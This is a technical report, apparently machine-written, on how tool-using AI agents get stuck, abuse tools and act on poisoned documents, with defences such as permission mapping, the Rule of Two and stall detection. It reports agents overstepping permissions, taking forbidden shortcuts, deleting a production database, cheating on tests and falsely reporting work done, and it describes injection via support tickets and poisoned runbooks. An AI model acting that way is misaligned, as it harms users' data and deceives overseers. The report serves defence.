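# Local optima, tool abuse and knowledge poisoning in AI agents with tools: how they arise and how to guard against them

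## Background: how an agent with tools pursues a goal, and three ways it fails

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to work toward a goal. A language model alone takes in text and produces text. Tools are functions it can call to read from or change the world around it, for example to search the web, query a database, run a command on a server or send an email. People now use agents to write code, serve customers and run computer systems.

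This report covers three ways an agent with tools can fail. It can settle on a poor solution and stop improving, which is known in mathematical optimisation as a local optimum. It can use its tools to do things nobody authorised, which is tool abuse (many papers say "tool misuse"). And it can act on false or hostile content in the documents and notes it relies on, which is knowledge poisoning. Each failure can occur alone, but each makes the others more likely.

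### The agent loop

A model answers a question in one pass, but an agent works in many stages. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent collects information, picks an action, carries it out, and uses the result to choose the next one. To do this, the model needs a harness, the ordinary software around it that runs its tool calls, keeps its history and enforces limits.

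On each turn of the loop, the harness sends the model a text that contains the goal, a list of the tools with their arguments, any rules the agent must follow, and a record of everything so far. The model replies with some reasoning and usually a tool call. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the record and sends the longer text back for the next turn. The loop ends when the model declares the task finished or the harness stops it for taking too many turns. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) found this cycle in agents that rebook flights, handle shop returns and look up medical records.

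Shahriar and colleagues divide the loop more finely, into eight stages: perceiving the request, retrieving relevant documents, reasoning, planning, selecting an action, executing it, observing the result, and reflecting. Simple agents skip planning and reflection, and an agent may select, execute and observe many times within a single plan. The tool interface and the agent's memory are outside the loop and persist as it repeats. Agent memory means notes that the agent or its harness stores in one session and retrieves in later ones. In February 2026, *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, studied OpenClaw, an open-source harness. OpenClaw keeps long-term memory in one text file and daily logs in others, and it inserts the agent's operating instructions into the model's input on every turn. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions.

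The model receives only what the harness passes to it. *ComplexMCP* (2026) therefore models the agent as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a decision-maker that receives observations but never the full state of the world. An agent that looks after a server, for example, has only a number from a metrics tool, a line from a log, a page from a manual and its own earlier notes, and it can check any of these only by calling another tool.

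### A slow shop, and the space the agent moves through

In an invented example, an online shop's pages take 900 milliseconds to load, and the shop gives an operations agent the goal of cutting the load time to below 200 ms. The agent can read performance metrics, edit settings, query and change the database, search the runbook (the team's written procedures for running the system) and send email. The database also contains customers' support tickets, which the agent can read.

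The agent starts with the cache, which stores the results of frequent queries so that the database doesn't have to compute them again. Tuning it brings the load time down to 600 ms, after which no cache setting lowers it further. A new index on the orders table would help, because the database could use it to find rows without scanning the whole table. Building the index would put extra load on the database and slow the pages to 1,100 ms, but once it was complete they would load in 150 ms.

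The agent's state space is the set of all situations it could bring about, linked by the actions its tools allow. *LLM-First Search* (2025) gives the usual formal version, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule for how an action leads from one state to the next, and a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The language model supplies the policy π(a | s, task), the probability of each action given the current state and the task. For the shop, a state is a full description of settings, data and notes, and an action is a tool call.

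An agent's tools determine which steps it can take. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) formalizes this by treating each tool as a contract, with a set R of things the agent must know before the call and a set E of things the call produces. For example, a tool that builds an index might require the name of the slow query, which a metrics tool might produce. Without the metrics tool, the agent can't build the index, even though it still has the tool to do so.

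The model narrows the space further because it tends to propose only some of the legal moves. *Where to Search* (2025) let a model move up, down, left or right on a grid, asked it repeatedly for its next cell, and drew an arrow only where a majority of its answers agreed. The arrows formed a sparser graph inside the graph of legal moves. An agent may therefore be stuck because no available call would help or because the model does not propose one that would, and the two cases look the same from outside.

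### Local optima

Let V(s) be the value of a state; for the shop it is the load time with a minus sign, so that faster is better. Let N(s) be the neighbours of s, meaning the states that one tool call can reach. Then s is a local optimum if

V(s′) ≤ V(s) for every s′ in N(s), while some state s\* further away has V(s\*) > V(s).

Textbooks usually leave out the second condition, so by their definition the best possible state is also a local optimum. Keeping the condition limits the term to the harmful case.

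After the cache tuning, the shop is in such a state, at least with respect to cache settings and the index. V is −600. Other cache settings give −600 or less, starting the index gives −1,100, and the state worth −150 lies one step beyond that. Greedy search, a strategy that keeps a change only if it improves the score at once, would start the index, read 1,100 ms, and undo it. A language model isn't inherently a greedy searcher, and it may well have learned in training that index builds are slow and temporary, and wait. But an agent that judges each call by the next metric reading will behave like a greedy searcher, whatever it learned in training.

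N(s) depends on the tools, so the set of local optima does too. Researchers who design search algorithms have known this for decades. They call the set of permitted moves a neighbourhood, and *A History of Metaheuristics* (2017) reports that a local optimum for one kind of move is usually not one for another. Variable neighbourhood descent, which *Exact and Metaheuristic Approaches for the Production Leveling Problem* (2020) applies to factory scheduling, uses this fact by switching to the next kind of move when one stops helping. It returns to the first kind as soon as it finds an improvement.

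Suppose the shop's agent gets a tool that builds the index on a copy of the database and swaps the copy in when it is ready. The 150 ms state is now a neighbour of the 600 ms state, so 600 ms is no longer a local optimum. If the shop instead takes away the agent's right to change the database, the agent can no longer reach 150 ms, and it should report that 600 ms is the best it can do. Adding tools never removes an improving step that was already there, but it can make a distant better state reachable, which turns what used to be the best attainable state into a local optimum.

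Song and colleagues studied 142 failed runs and traced 27% to 30% of the failures, depending on the model, to agents that never gathered the information the task required.

### Tool abuse

Tool abuse is the use of a tool that the agent is allowed to use, but for an effect its user did not authorise or far more often than the task needs. The shop's agent, for example, has permission to change the database, and it could make the pages faster by deleting old orders. The shop never wanted to lose its order history, but V measures only how many milliseconds the pages take to load.

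This happens in ordinary work without any attacker. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents, classifies 10.2% of misalignment episodes as overreach initiated by the agent. In some, the developer asked a question about the code and the agent took it as permission to change the code; in others, the agent responded to a narrow request by building new infrastructure that nobody had asked for. Excessive use can also start with an ordinary request. When a researcher asked an agent in *Agents of Chaos* to monitor a file, the agent started two background scripts with no condition for ending them and reported that the setup was complete.

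An outsider can also cause tool abuse. For example, a support ticket might contain an ordinary complaint followed by an instruction for the operations agent to send the customer table to a certain address for verification. If the agent complies, this is a successful indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads, as if its user had given them. The weakness is in the loop itself, because the user's goal and the stranger's ticket both reach the model as text, and the model has to work out from the text alone which one has authority.

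### Knowledge poisoning

Knowledge poisoning is when someone puts false or hostile content in the documents or memory that an agent later relies on. In the shop, an attacker adds a page to the runbook saying that a certain table is left over from an old system and no longer used. The checkout still reads that table on every purchase.

The page works without containing a command because the agent draws the obvious conclusion from a false premise. A more careful agent may be more exposed. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) shows this with a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them. In one scenario, the attack added four entries describing a fake monitoring account at an address belonging to the attacker, and the agent reported that the company was collecting its security events there. In another, the planted facts put a malicious software library two links away from the application,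 where a shallow check would miss it. The agent searched deeply enough to find the library and reported it as a normal dependency.

Runbooks and tickets are natural targets. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, counts both as untrusted inputs, along with on-call notes and chat transcripts. They may be malicious, or just stale or incomplete. Even a page written in good faith that was correct two years ago can lead the shop to lose the same table.

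Poisoning differs from the injected ticket in what it contains and how long it lasts. The ticket contains an order, which takes effect in the session in which the agent reads it. The runbook page contains information that the agent relies on in later tool calls, and it can mislead the agent in every session that retrieves it until someone takes the page down. A filter that searches documents for commands would not catch it. The two categories can overlap, since an attacker can also store an instruction in a memory file, which is poisoning because of where it is stored and injection because of how it works.

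In training-data poisoning, by contrast, the attacker slips texts into the data a developer uses to train the model. Training carries their effect into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The shop can repair its runbook by deleting a page, but it can't repair the weights by editing its documents. Every other company that uses the same model has the same defect.

### How the failures feed one another

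The agent at 600 ms can no longer make the pages faster by tuning the cache, and starting the index makes them slower. Deleting old orders would make them faster immediately, but the user would not permit it. Let P(s) be the neighbours of s that the user would permit. The state is a local optimum within P(s) but not within N(s), so an agent that chooses steps by load time alone will delete the orders. A scoped tool, whose permissions go no further than the task needs, would remove the deletion from N(s). An approval gate would hold the deletion until a person, or a second model standing in for one, allowed it.

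*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this situation by giving ten models seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a forbidden shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to run out of budget, and the shortcut is to move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models produced about two thirds of those cases, so the behavior was rare for most of the models tested. When the experimenters blocked the official route, so that only the shortcut could finish the job, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points over the matched baseline.

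*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher figures for twelve models from 2024 and 2025. The safe tool always returned an error, and the instructions explicitly warned the agent against a harmful tool that would do the same job. The models used the harmful tool in 18.6% of scenarios on average, and in 46.9% when they also received messages about deadlines, money or the agent's own replacement. Part of this rise may come from spending more time with a broken tool, since a run could last 156 turns with the full series of messages but only 12 without any.

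Having no permitted way to reach its goal looks like a steadier cause of an agent's rule-breaking than urgency. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) describe an agent that had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning under a rule against flying. It searched the trains, found that the fastest arrived five hours late, retried, and then booked a flight "as an exception". Given the same conflict with no mention of urgency, it declined and explained why. This suggests that urgency matters, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no comparable effect from telling the model that success was critical. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) points to the lack of a permitted option. In its simulated economy, one cost target eventually fell to 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Five models paid the illegal wage and three kept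 to the minimum, while runs whose target never dropped below the minimum stayed fully compliant.

Some of the effect also comes from instructions that leave priorities open. In the coding tasks of *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), the tests contradicted the specification, and five models cheated to pass the tests in 88% of the relevant runs. After the experimenters added one sentence saying which took priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes. This result is encouraging and the remedy is easy to try, but unclear priorities cannot explain every case. In *Instrumental Choices*, some models took the shortcut when the official route was blocked, even though it was expressly forbidden.

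A stuck agent can also put false statements in its own records. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, someone other than an agent's owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret, but the agent had no tool for deleting email. After looking for other means, it proposed resetting the whole mail set-up, asked for confirmation, and wiped its local mail installation. It then reported the secret deleted, although the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's server. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), the experimenters removed an agent's permitted moves one by one until no honest answer satisfied all its rules, and GPT-4o produced audit restrictions and error codes that were not in its instructions. *SCOPE* (2025) reports agents that made up the contents of a file after a tool error. If the harness saves such a statement to memory, the next session retrieves it as fact, and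 the agent's notes are poisoned without an attacker.

False content can in turn stop an agent from trying options that would work. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, lists among its failure patterns an agent that treats a single "not found" as final. After starting the index, reading 1,100 ms and undoing it, the shop's agent might record that indexes slow the shop down. That lesson would be wrong even though the measurement was accurate, and every later session that retrieved the note would leave the index alone. An attacker can also plant a false lesson. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which someone sends a coding agent false failure reports about a secure software library and false success reports about a malicious one, until the agent recommends the malicious one to its users.

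Knowledge poisoning can easily lead to tool abuse. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites attacks in which outsiders sent a system crafted requests that left misleading entries in its monitoring data. Those entries led the agents that read them to compromise their own server clusters. In the shop, the agent, stuck at 600 ms, could search the runbook for ideas, find the planted page, conclude that the table is unneeded, and drop it. Every call would go through a tool the agent was meant to have, and the load time would improve, but customers would be unable to pay.

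## Map what the agent can reach and who can write what it reads

Without running the shop's agent, you can discover that a runbook page could lead it to drop a table. You only need to list the agent's tools, then list the sources of the text it reads and who can write to each one, and then trace each path that starts at a source outsiders can write to and ends at a tool that can do serious harm.

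### List the tools and the sources

A map of what the agent can reach should list the credential each tool uses, whether the tool reads or writes, and whether anyone can undo its effects. The credential matters more than the tool's name, because a tool named "query" that logs in as the database administrator can delete tables. Credentials can also leak from one agent to another. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a coding assistant with a powerful access token for GitHub, a site that hosts code. The token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handoff, and an attacker's request to that second agent can then make a private repository public or delete it. The map should therefore also include any password or token the agent could find in its notes or in a tool's output.

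Some tools that look read-only can send data out. To fetch a web page, a tool sends a request to an address, and the agent can write stolen data into that address. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) counts loading an image or giving the user a link to click as ways to send data out for the same reason. The shop can undo only some of the agent's actions. It can restore a setting if it saved the old value, and a deleted row if it has a backup that the agent can't also delete, but it can't recall an email.

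The next step is to list everything the agent reads and who can put text there, since people can often add text to a source without having permission to edit it. Customers can't edit the shop's metrics, but a report of slow queries may contain the words they typed into the search box. Tools are sources too, because their descriptions and outputs reach the model as text. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, an attacker plants metadata that makes a GitHub tool return suggestions for further steps, and the agent carries them out with its own credentials.

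For the shop's agent, the finished list might look like this:

| Tool | Credential | Reads or writes | Who can write what it returns | Can the shop undo its effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Monitoring account | Reads | The shop's software; customers, through search terms | Nothing to undo |
| Settings | Server administrator | Both | Staff and the agent | Yes, from saved copies |
| Database | Database administrator | Both | Staff, the agent and the shop's software; anyone, through support tickets | An index, yes; deleted rows, only from a backup |
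| Runbook search | Staff reader account | Reads | Any employee | Nothing to undo |
| Email | Operations mailbox | Writes | Nobody, since it only sends | No |
| Agent memory | The harness's storage | Both | The agent, and so anyone whose text it reads | Yes, if the harness keeps old versions |

### Trace the paths

The last row shows why a single pass through the sources isn't enough. A source is open to outsiders if an outsider can write to it directly, or if an agent that reads an open source can write to it. Whoever draws the map should apply this rule repeatedly until it finds no more open sources. In the shop, the tickets and the search terms are open from the start. The agent reads both and writes its own notes, so the notes are open too. The runbook stays closed to customers as long as only employees write it. If the shop also ran a support agent that turned solved tickets into runbook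 pages, the runbook would be open.

Within a session, anything the agent has read can influence any later call, so every source that outsiders can write to has a path to every tool. The map is most useful when it identifies the paths that end in serious harm. One goes from a ticket through the customer table to the email tool. Another goes from a ticket to the deletion of orders. Sotiropoulos describes a similar case, in which a tool accepts commands such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old, delete them, and email the affected data out, all within its permissions. A third path goes from a ticket into the agent's notes and causes harm in a later session, long after staff have closed the ticket.

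The map can also show simple fixes. An agent that tunes a database doesn't need to read support tickets, so blocking its access to them would cut all three of these paths at their start, although the search terms would remain.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), illustrated the idea with what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translated users' code, had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to write there.

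The code that wrote the debugging output was originally correct. On Hardy's analysis, it became wrong when the company added the new permission, and noticing this would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Similarly, a ticket system that was harmless while the agent could only read metrics can become dangerous when someone gives the agent an email tool, so the map needs rechecking after every new tool or permission.

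Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had the company's permission to write statistics and the user's permission to write debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one applied to a given write. Agents are in much the same position. The shop's agent has the shop's database account, gets its goal from an engineer and reads text from customers.

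Tymshare's programmers knew which file was for the company and which was for the user, but a language model has only the text to go by, and Willison argues that models can't reliably tell from it whose request they are carrying out. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) argues that a valid credential may get an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there, so security teams must also verify on whose behalf it is acting.

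Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and grant the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but couldn't give it one for the billing file because he didn't have it. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents. They would help where each call carries only the authority of the person who asked for it. But an agent that holds one capability for the customer table and another for the mailbox could still follow instructions in a ticket to use them together.

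### Two screening rules

Two rules of thumb help with a quick first check of the map. The first is Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has all three. The theft needs all of them because the attacker's instructions arrive in the untrusted content and direct the agent to send the private data out through the external channel.

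Willison's example is a GitHub connector built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to agents. The connector could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone can file. It could also open pull requests, which are proposed code changes that could expose what it had read. Vendors have mostly fixed such flaws in their own products by closing the channel through which data could leave. That doesn't protect people who combine tools from different makers, because no single vendor controls the combination. Willison advises them to avoid the trifecta entirely. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

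The second rule is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). It builds on the trifecta and on a 2019 guideline for the Chromium browser. That guideline, which Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, reproduces, tells programmers never to combine untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Under Meta's rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
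- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't run autonomously. Its actions need a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

Meta uses an email assistant as an example. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so the attacker's message never reaches it. Without B, it works in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive. Without C, it writes only to trusted recipients, or sends a message only after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change its configuration during a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because instructions from a web page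 may still be in the model's input.

The shop's agent has all three properties, and it also meets the trifecta, so by either rule it shouldn't run unsupervised as it stands.

### Cases the rules miss

Suppose the shop removes the email tool and the agent has no other outward channel. The agent no longer has the full trifecta, but instructions in a ticket could still lead it to delete the order history. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft, and he praises Meta for adding changes of state. The Rule of Two flags this agent because it reads untrusted tickets (A), has access to the production database (B) and can delete records (C).

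Willison also objected to Meta's rule. Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", and he pointed out that an agent with A and C could do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, for instance inside an isolated test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Under Ayzenberg's reading, the rule covers Willison's case, but only if someone correctly judges which systems are sensitive. If a shop left its cache settings off the sensitive list, a bad change to them could still take down its website.

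Neither rule helps when no outsider is involved. If the shop blocks all text from customers and gives the agent back its email tool, the agent has only B and C and satisfies both rules. It could still delete old orders to reduce the load time, or follow an outdated runbook page. Meta says its rule doesn't cover agent mistakes or excessive privileges. One design Meta considers acceptable is a coding agent that changes production systems with as little human intervention as possible. Sotiropoulos describes an incident on the coding platform Replit in which an agent invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database.

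A read-only agent can also cause harm. If the shop's agent had A and B but couldn't change anything, it could still read a planted page and tell an engineer that the checkout table is unused. The engineer might then drop the table, and the shop would lose its payments just as if the agent had dropped it. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome, which seems right for a chatbot but not for this agent. Asking a person to confirm actions leaves a similar weakness. Meta concedes that users may click through a warning, and Evoke Security (2025), a security company, objects that confirmation shifts the burden onto users.

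The builder should therefore go over the map again, starting from the tools. For every tool with serious effects that are hard to undo, the builder should ask what would happen if the agent used it wrongly without being misled. In the shop, this check identifies the database and email tools even after every outsider has lost access.

### Risk lists and official guidance

A builder can check the finished map against published lists of risks. The best known is the Top 10 for agentic applications from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues common security flaws in software. OWASP (2025) published the 2026 edition in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents the ten categories, with real incidents for most of them.

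Three categories match paths on the shop's map: agent goal hijack (hidden instructions redirect the agent), tool misuse, and memory and context poisoning. Three more concern what the agent runs on or executes: identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, and unexpected code execution. Insecure inter-agent communication and cascading failures matter mainly when several agents work together. Human-agent trust exploitation covers confident explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions, similar to the case of the misled engineer. The last category is rogue agents, with the Replit deletion as its example.

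The list is broader than either screening rule because some of its categories don't require an attacker. In Sotiropoulos's example of a cascading failure, a detection agent mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack, and other agents shut down services in response. The false alarm could come from an attacker or the model's own error. But tool misuse has a narrower meaning in his summary than in this report. He attributes it to manipulated prompts or privileges, which would leave out an agent that deletes orders to meet its target.

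Excessive agency, a category in OWASP's separate 2026 list for language-model applications, fits that agent better. It means giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, and it is a risk whether an attacker or a mistake sets off the harm. The list ranks prompt injection first and excessive agency third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

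CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agentic AI on 1 May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NCSC-NZ's *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services* says it covers threats to agents, vulnerabilities within them, and risks that arise from their own behaviour. The last of these addresses unprompted mistakes more clearly than most of OWASP's categories do. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, a law firm's summary, reports that the agencies recommend having security controls from the outset and deploying agents gradually, starting with lower-risk tasks. The shop could follow this by first letting its agent read metrics and propose changes, then letting it edit settings, and giving it write access to the database last.

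These documents are about security and barely cover agents that get stuck. OWASP's tool misuse category comes closest. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* explains that this category maps to "Resource Overload" in OWASP's companion list of threats, which covers loops that call tools repeatedly and run up costs. A check for overload would catch an agent that queried the metrics ten thousand times in an hour, but not the shop's agent if it stopped at 600 ms after a dozen calls and reported that it had done its best. The shop wouldn't see this stall on its map either, because it draws the map before the agent runs.

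## Detect when an agent is stuck, and get it moving again

A stall appears only once the agent is running. The harness is well placed to detect it because every tool call and result passes through the harness. It can track what the agent has tried and whether the best score has improved, but it can't determine whether a better state exists further away.

### Signs of a stuck agent

The easiest case to detect is an agent that repeats an action that has just failed. *ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a loop ratio, the share of an agent's actions that immediately repeat the same action in the same state without making progress. Models with higher loop ratios solved fewer tasks. A harness can detect such repeats by storing the state and call at each step and comparing them with the previous ones.

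Exact matching flags some harmless repetition and misses some agents that are stuck. While the shop's index is building, the agent should keep reading the metrics, even though those calls are identical. An agent that changes the cache size from 512 to 513 megabytes and then to 514 is stuck, but exact matching misses it because no two calls are the same.

A flat best score gives the second agent away. Let b(k) be the best score after k steps. The agent has stalled if

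b(k) − b(k − W) ≤ δ,

where W is the stall window, the number of steps the harness looks back, and δ is the largest gain it treats as negligible. This test needs a score that can rise gradually. If the task is to get a software project to run, the score stays at 0 until the moment it becomes 1, so the harness would report a stall even in runs that were about to succeed. The builder then needs a substitute, such as the number of tests that pass.

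An agent can also commit to one option too early, and neither check would detect this if the option worked fairly well. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model delegate arithmetic questions to one of two partners for 50 rounds. One partner answered correctly with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.5. The model didn't know these rates, but before each choice it saw how often it had used each partner and how well each had done. Over 30 runs, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to settle on one partner, sometimes the weaker one, within the first few rounds and stay with it.

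An agent can easily make this mistake by chance. If the model tries each partner once, the better partner fails and the weaker one succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Even after 25 questions to each partner, the weaker one would be ahead about one time in five. An agent can therefore explore well and still end up with the wrong partner, so it should keep checking the other one occasionally. The loss in this experiment was modest, since sending 50 questions to the weaker partner meant five fewer correct answers on average.

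For comparison, Choi and colleagues ran an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, a standard algorithm for such choices. In its usual form, it picks the option with the largest value of

m + c√(ln t / n),

where m is the option's success rate so far, n is the number of times the rule has tried it, t is the total number of tries, and c is a constant. The second term is large for an option with few tries, so the rule keeps returning to a neglected partner until the evidence against it is strong. It chose the better partner much more consistently than the models did.

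### Agents that have to discover the rules

OdysseyArena offers evidence about why agents get stuck. It has 120 tasks, 30 of each of four kinds, and the agent has to discover the rules by acting. In Turn On Lights, it must switch on every light in a network, but each light responds only if the other lights meet a hidden condition. In Repo System, it must install the right packages to make a Python project run, but fixing one package can break another because of hidden version conflicts. In AI Trading, it invests in stocks whose prices follow hidden factors. In Energy Dispatch, it runs a power grid for 120 days while wind and solar output follow hidden cycles. The agent has 200 steps in Turn On Lights and 120 in each of the others.

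The light puzzles can contain local optima. Suppose light 3 responds only when light 2 is on and light 1 is off. An agent with lights 1 and 2 on must turn light 1 off before it can change light 3, which leaves it with fewer lights on.

The table gives average results over four attempts per task for people and for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model overall. The last column shows how the model did when the experimenters told it the rules.

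| Task | People | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Gemini, told the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn On Lights (success) | 81.7% | 44.2% | 100% |
| AI Trading (profit) | 92.6% | 67.7% | 135.5% |
| Energy Dispatch (success) | 25.0% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| Repo System (success) | 77.5% | 65.8% | 96.7% |

People led on three of the four kinds of task. On the fourth, Energy Dispatch, the model had the higher average, but people solved 60% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, while GPT-5, the best model by that measure, solved 40%.

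Knowing the rules almost eliminated the failures on the lights and the software projects. GPT-5 also rose from 28.3% to 100% on the lights. This suggests that these models could follow the rules but had trouble discovering them. Energy Dispatch doesn't fit this explanation, because Gemini's success rate fell from 30% to 16.7% when it was told the rules. That drop could be chance. Every success rate in the told-the-rules condition is a multiple of one thirtieth, so each task was probably run only once, which would make 16.7% just five successes out of 30. But knowing the rules wasn't enough to solve the task, perhaps because the agent still had to balance demand, cost, carbon and stability over 120 days.

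Xu and colleagues then read 47 of Gemini's failed runs. In 38, the agent settled on a weak strategy without systematically testing others. In 27, it gathered useful evidence but didn't use it. It repeated invalid actions in 13 and planned badly in only 2. A run could have several of these problems. A loop detector that flagged only the 13 runs with repeated actions would miss the other 34.

With the lights described above, a typical exploration mistake is to turn on light 2, find that light 3 now responds, and conclude that light 3 needs only light 2. The agent misses the condition on light 1 because light 1 happened to be off. It could have found that condition by changing one light at a time and retesting light 3.

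The memory failures may be partly due to the harness, which kept past actions and results but dropped the model's earlier reasoning. An agent that had worked out half of the rules would have to work them out again on every turn. In Repo System, cutting the model's history from 200 turns to 100 raised Gemini's success rate from 65.8% to 76.7%, while cutting it to 50 gave 70.8%. These differences may not mean much. If a turn is one step, the 150-turn and 200-turn settings both covered the entire 120-step run, yet they gave 70.0% and 65.8%.

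Longer reasoning before each action helped more clearly. On the lights task, the success rate of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rose from 7.5% at its low reasoning setting to 16.7% at medium and 27.5% at high. Adding a worked example to the instructions for Repo System made almost no difference.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 date from 2025, and newer models may explore better. Still, the effect of telling the models the rules suggests a simple remedy. The shop could note in its runbook that an index build slows the pages until it finishes, so that the agent wouldn't have to discover this. This would only help with rules that someone already knows, and only if the note is correct.

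### Greedy search, tree search and switching

When nobody can supply the rules, the harness can instead control how the agent explores. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of doing this on 18 machine-learning research tasks. In each task, the agent starts with working code and tries to improve a measure such as accuracy. All six agents used the same model (GPT-5.4) and code editor, and had the same 100 steps per run, so they differed mainly in how they chose what to try next. Each step executes the code's validation test once. Each agent had three runs per task, for 324 runs in total.

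The score for a run is

max(0, (p_agent − p_baseline) / |p_best − p_worst|),

where p_agent is the final result on a hidden test, p_baseline is the result of the original code, and p_best and p_worst are the best and worst possible values. Raising accuracy from 0.50 to 0.60 therefore scores 0.10.

The simplest agent, Autoresearch, is a greedy search that judges each change by its validation result. The AI Scientist v2 uses tree search, so it keeps earlier versions of the code and can return to them. It builds on the best version within each of four stages and keeps a journal of past experiments. The AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.193 and Autoresearch 0.192. The other four agents scored between 0.132 and 0.178. AIRA, which uses a more sophisticated tree search, was among the bottom two.

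Zou and colleagues suggest that the best strategy depends on how often small changes help. Greedy search improves quickly when many of them do. But when most changes fail, it discards every version that isn't immediately better, including some, like the shop's half-built index, that could have led to a large gain.

AdaptiveSearch, an agent built to test this idea, starts with a greedy search and checks for a stall over the last 50 steps. If the best score has risen by an average of no more than 0.0005 per step, or 0.025 in all, the agent permanently switches to exploring up to three branches in turn. Each branch starts from one of the best versions so far, and its first idea must use a different kind of method from the others. AdaptiveSearch scored 0.208.

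That is only 0.015 above the tree search, and a single run can shift the averages by almost that much. On one task, where the agent must train a model on a sequence of problems without letting it forget earlier ones, the tree search's best run scored 0.727 and its other two averaged about 0.16. Without that best run, one of 54, the tree search's overall average would be about 0.01 lower.

AdaptiveSearch also ran on the same 18 tasks that the idea came from. For each task, one of its settings used a number from the earlier 324 runs. A fair test would need new tasks.

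The split into dense and sparse tasks has a similar problem. On the nine tasks classified as dense, greedy search came first with 0.349 and AdaptiveSearch second with 0.345. On the nine sparse ones, AdaptiveSearch came first with 0.071, just ahead of the tree search with 0.067, while greedy search came sixth of seven with 0.035. This is the predicted pattern, but the researchers classified the tasks afterwards, from the agents' own results. For each run, they computed

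φ = Σ improvement / Σ (distance / greatest distance),

with both sums taken only over steps that beat the original code. Distance means how far the code had moved from its starting point. Because failed steps don't enter either sum, φ doesn't measure how often a change helps. On one of the "dense" tasks, which trains an image classifier under a privacy limit, three of the six agents never beat the original code in any run.

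So the evidence for switching is suggestive at best. The idea is still reasonable and easy to try, because the harness needs only the history of scores. But the long window delays the switch. AdaptiveSearch couldn't leave its greedy phase before step 51, which left at most 49 steps for the three branches, or about 16 each.

### Does more variety help?

One obvious response to a stall is to ask the agent for more varied ideas. In an earlier version of FML-bench, dated February 2026, Zou and colleagues reported that variety helped. They used a model trained on code to turn each version of an agent's program into a vector e, then measured the average distance of the n vectors from their mean ē:

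D = (1/n) Σ ‖e − ē‖.

A larger D correlated with better results on five of eight tasks, although not all five correlations were statistically significant. In the May 2026 version, the same measure had a correlation of only 0.09 with the final score, which could be chance (p = 0.09). The number of distinct groups of solutions per valid step had a correlation of 0.01.

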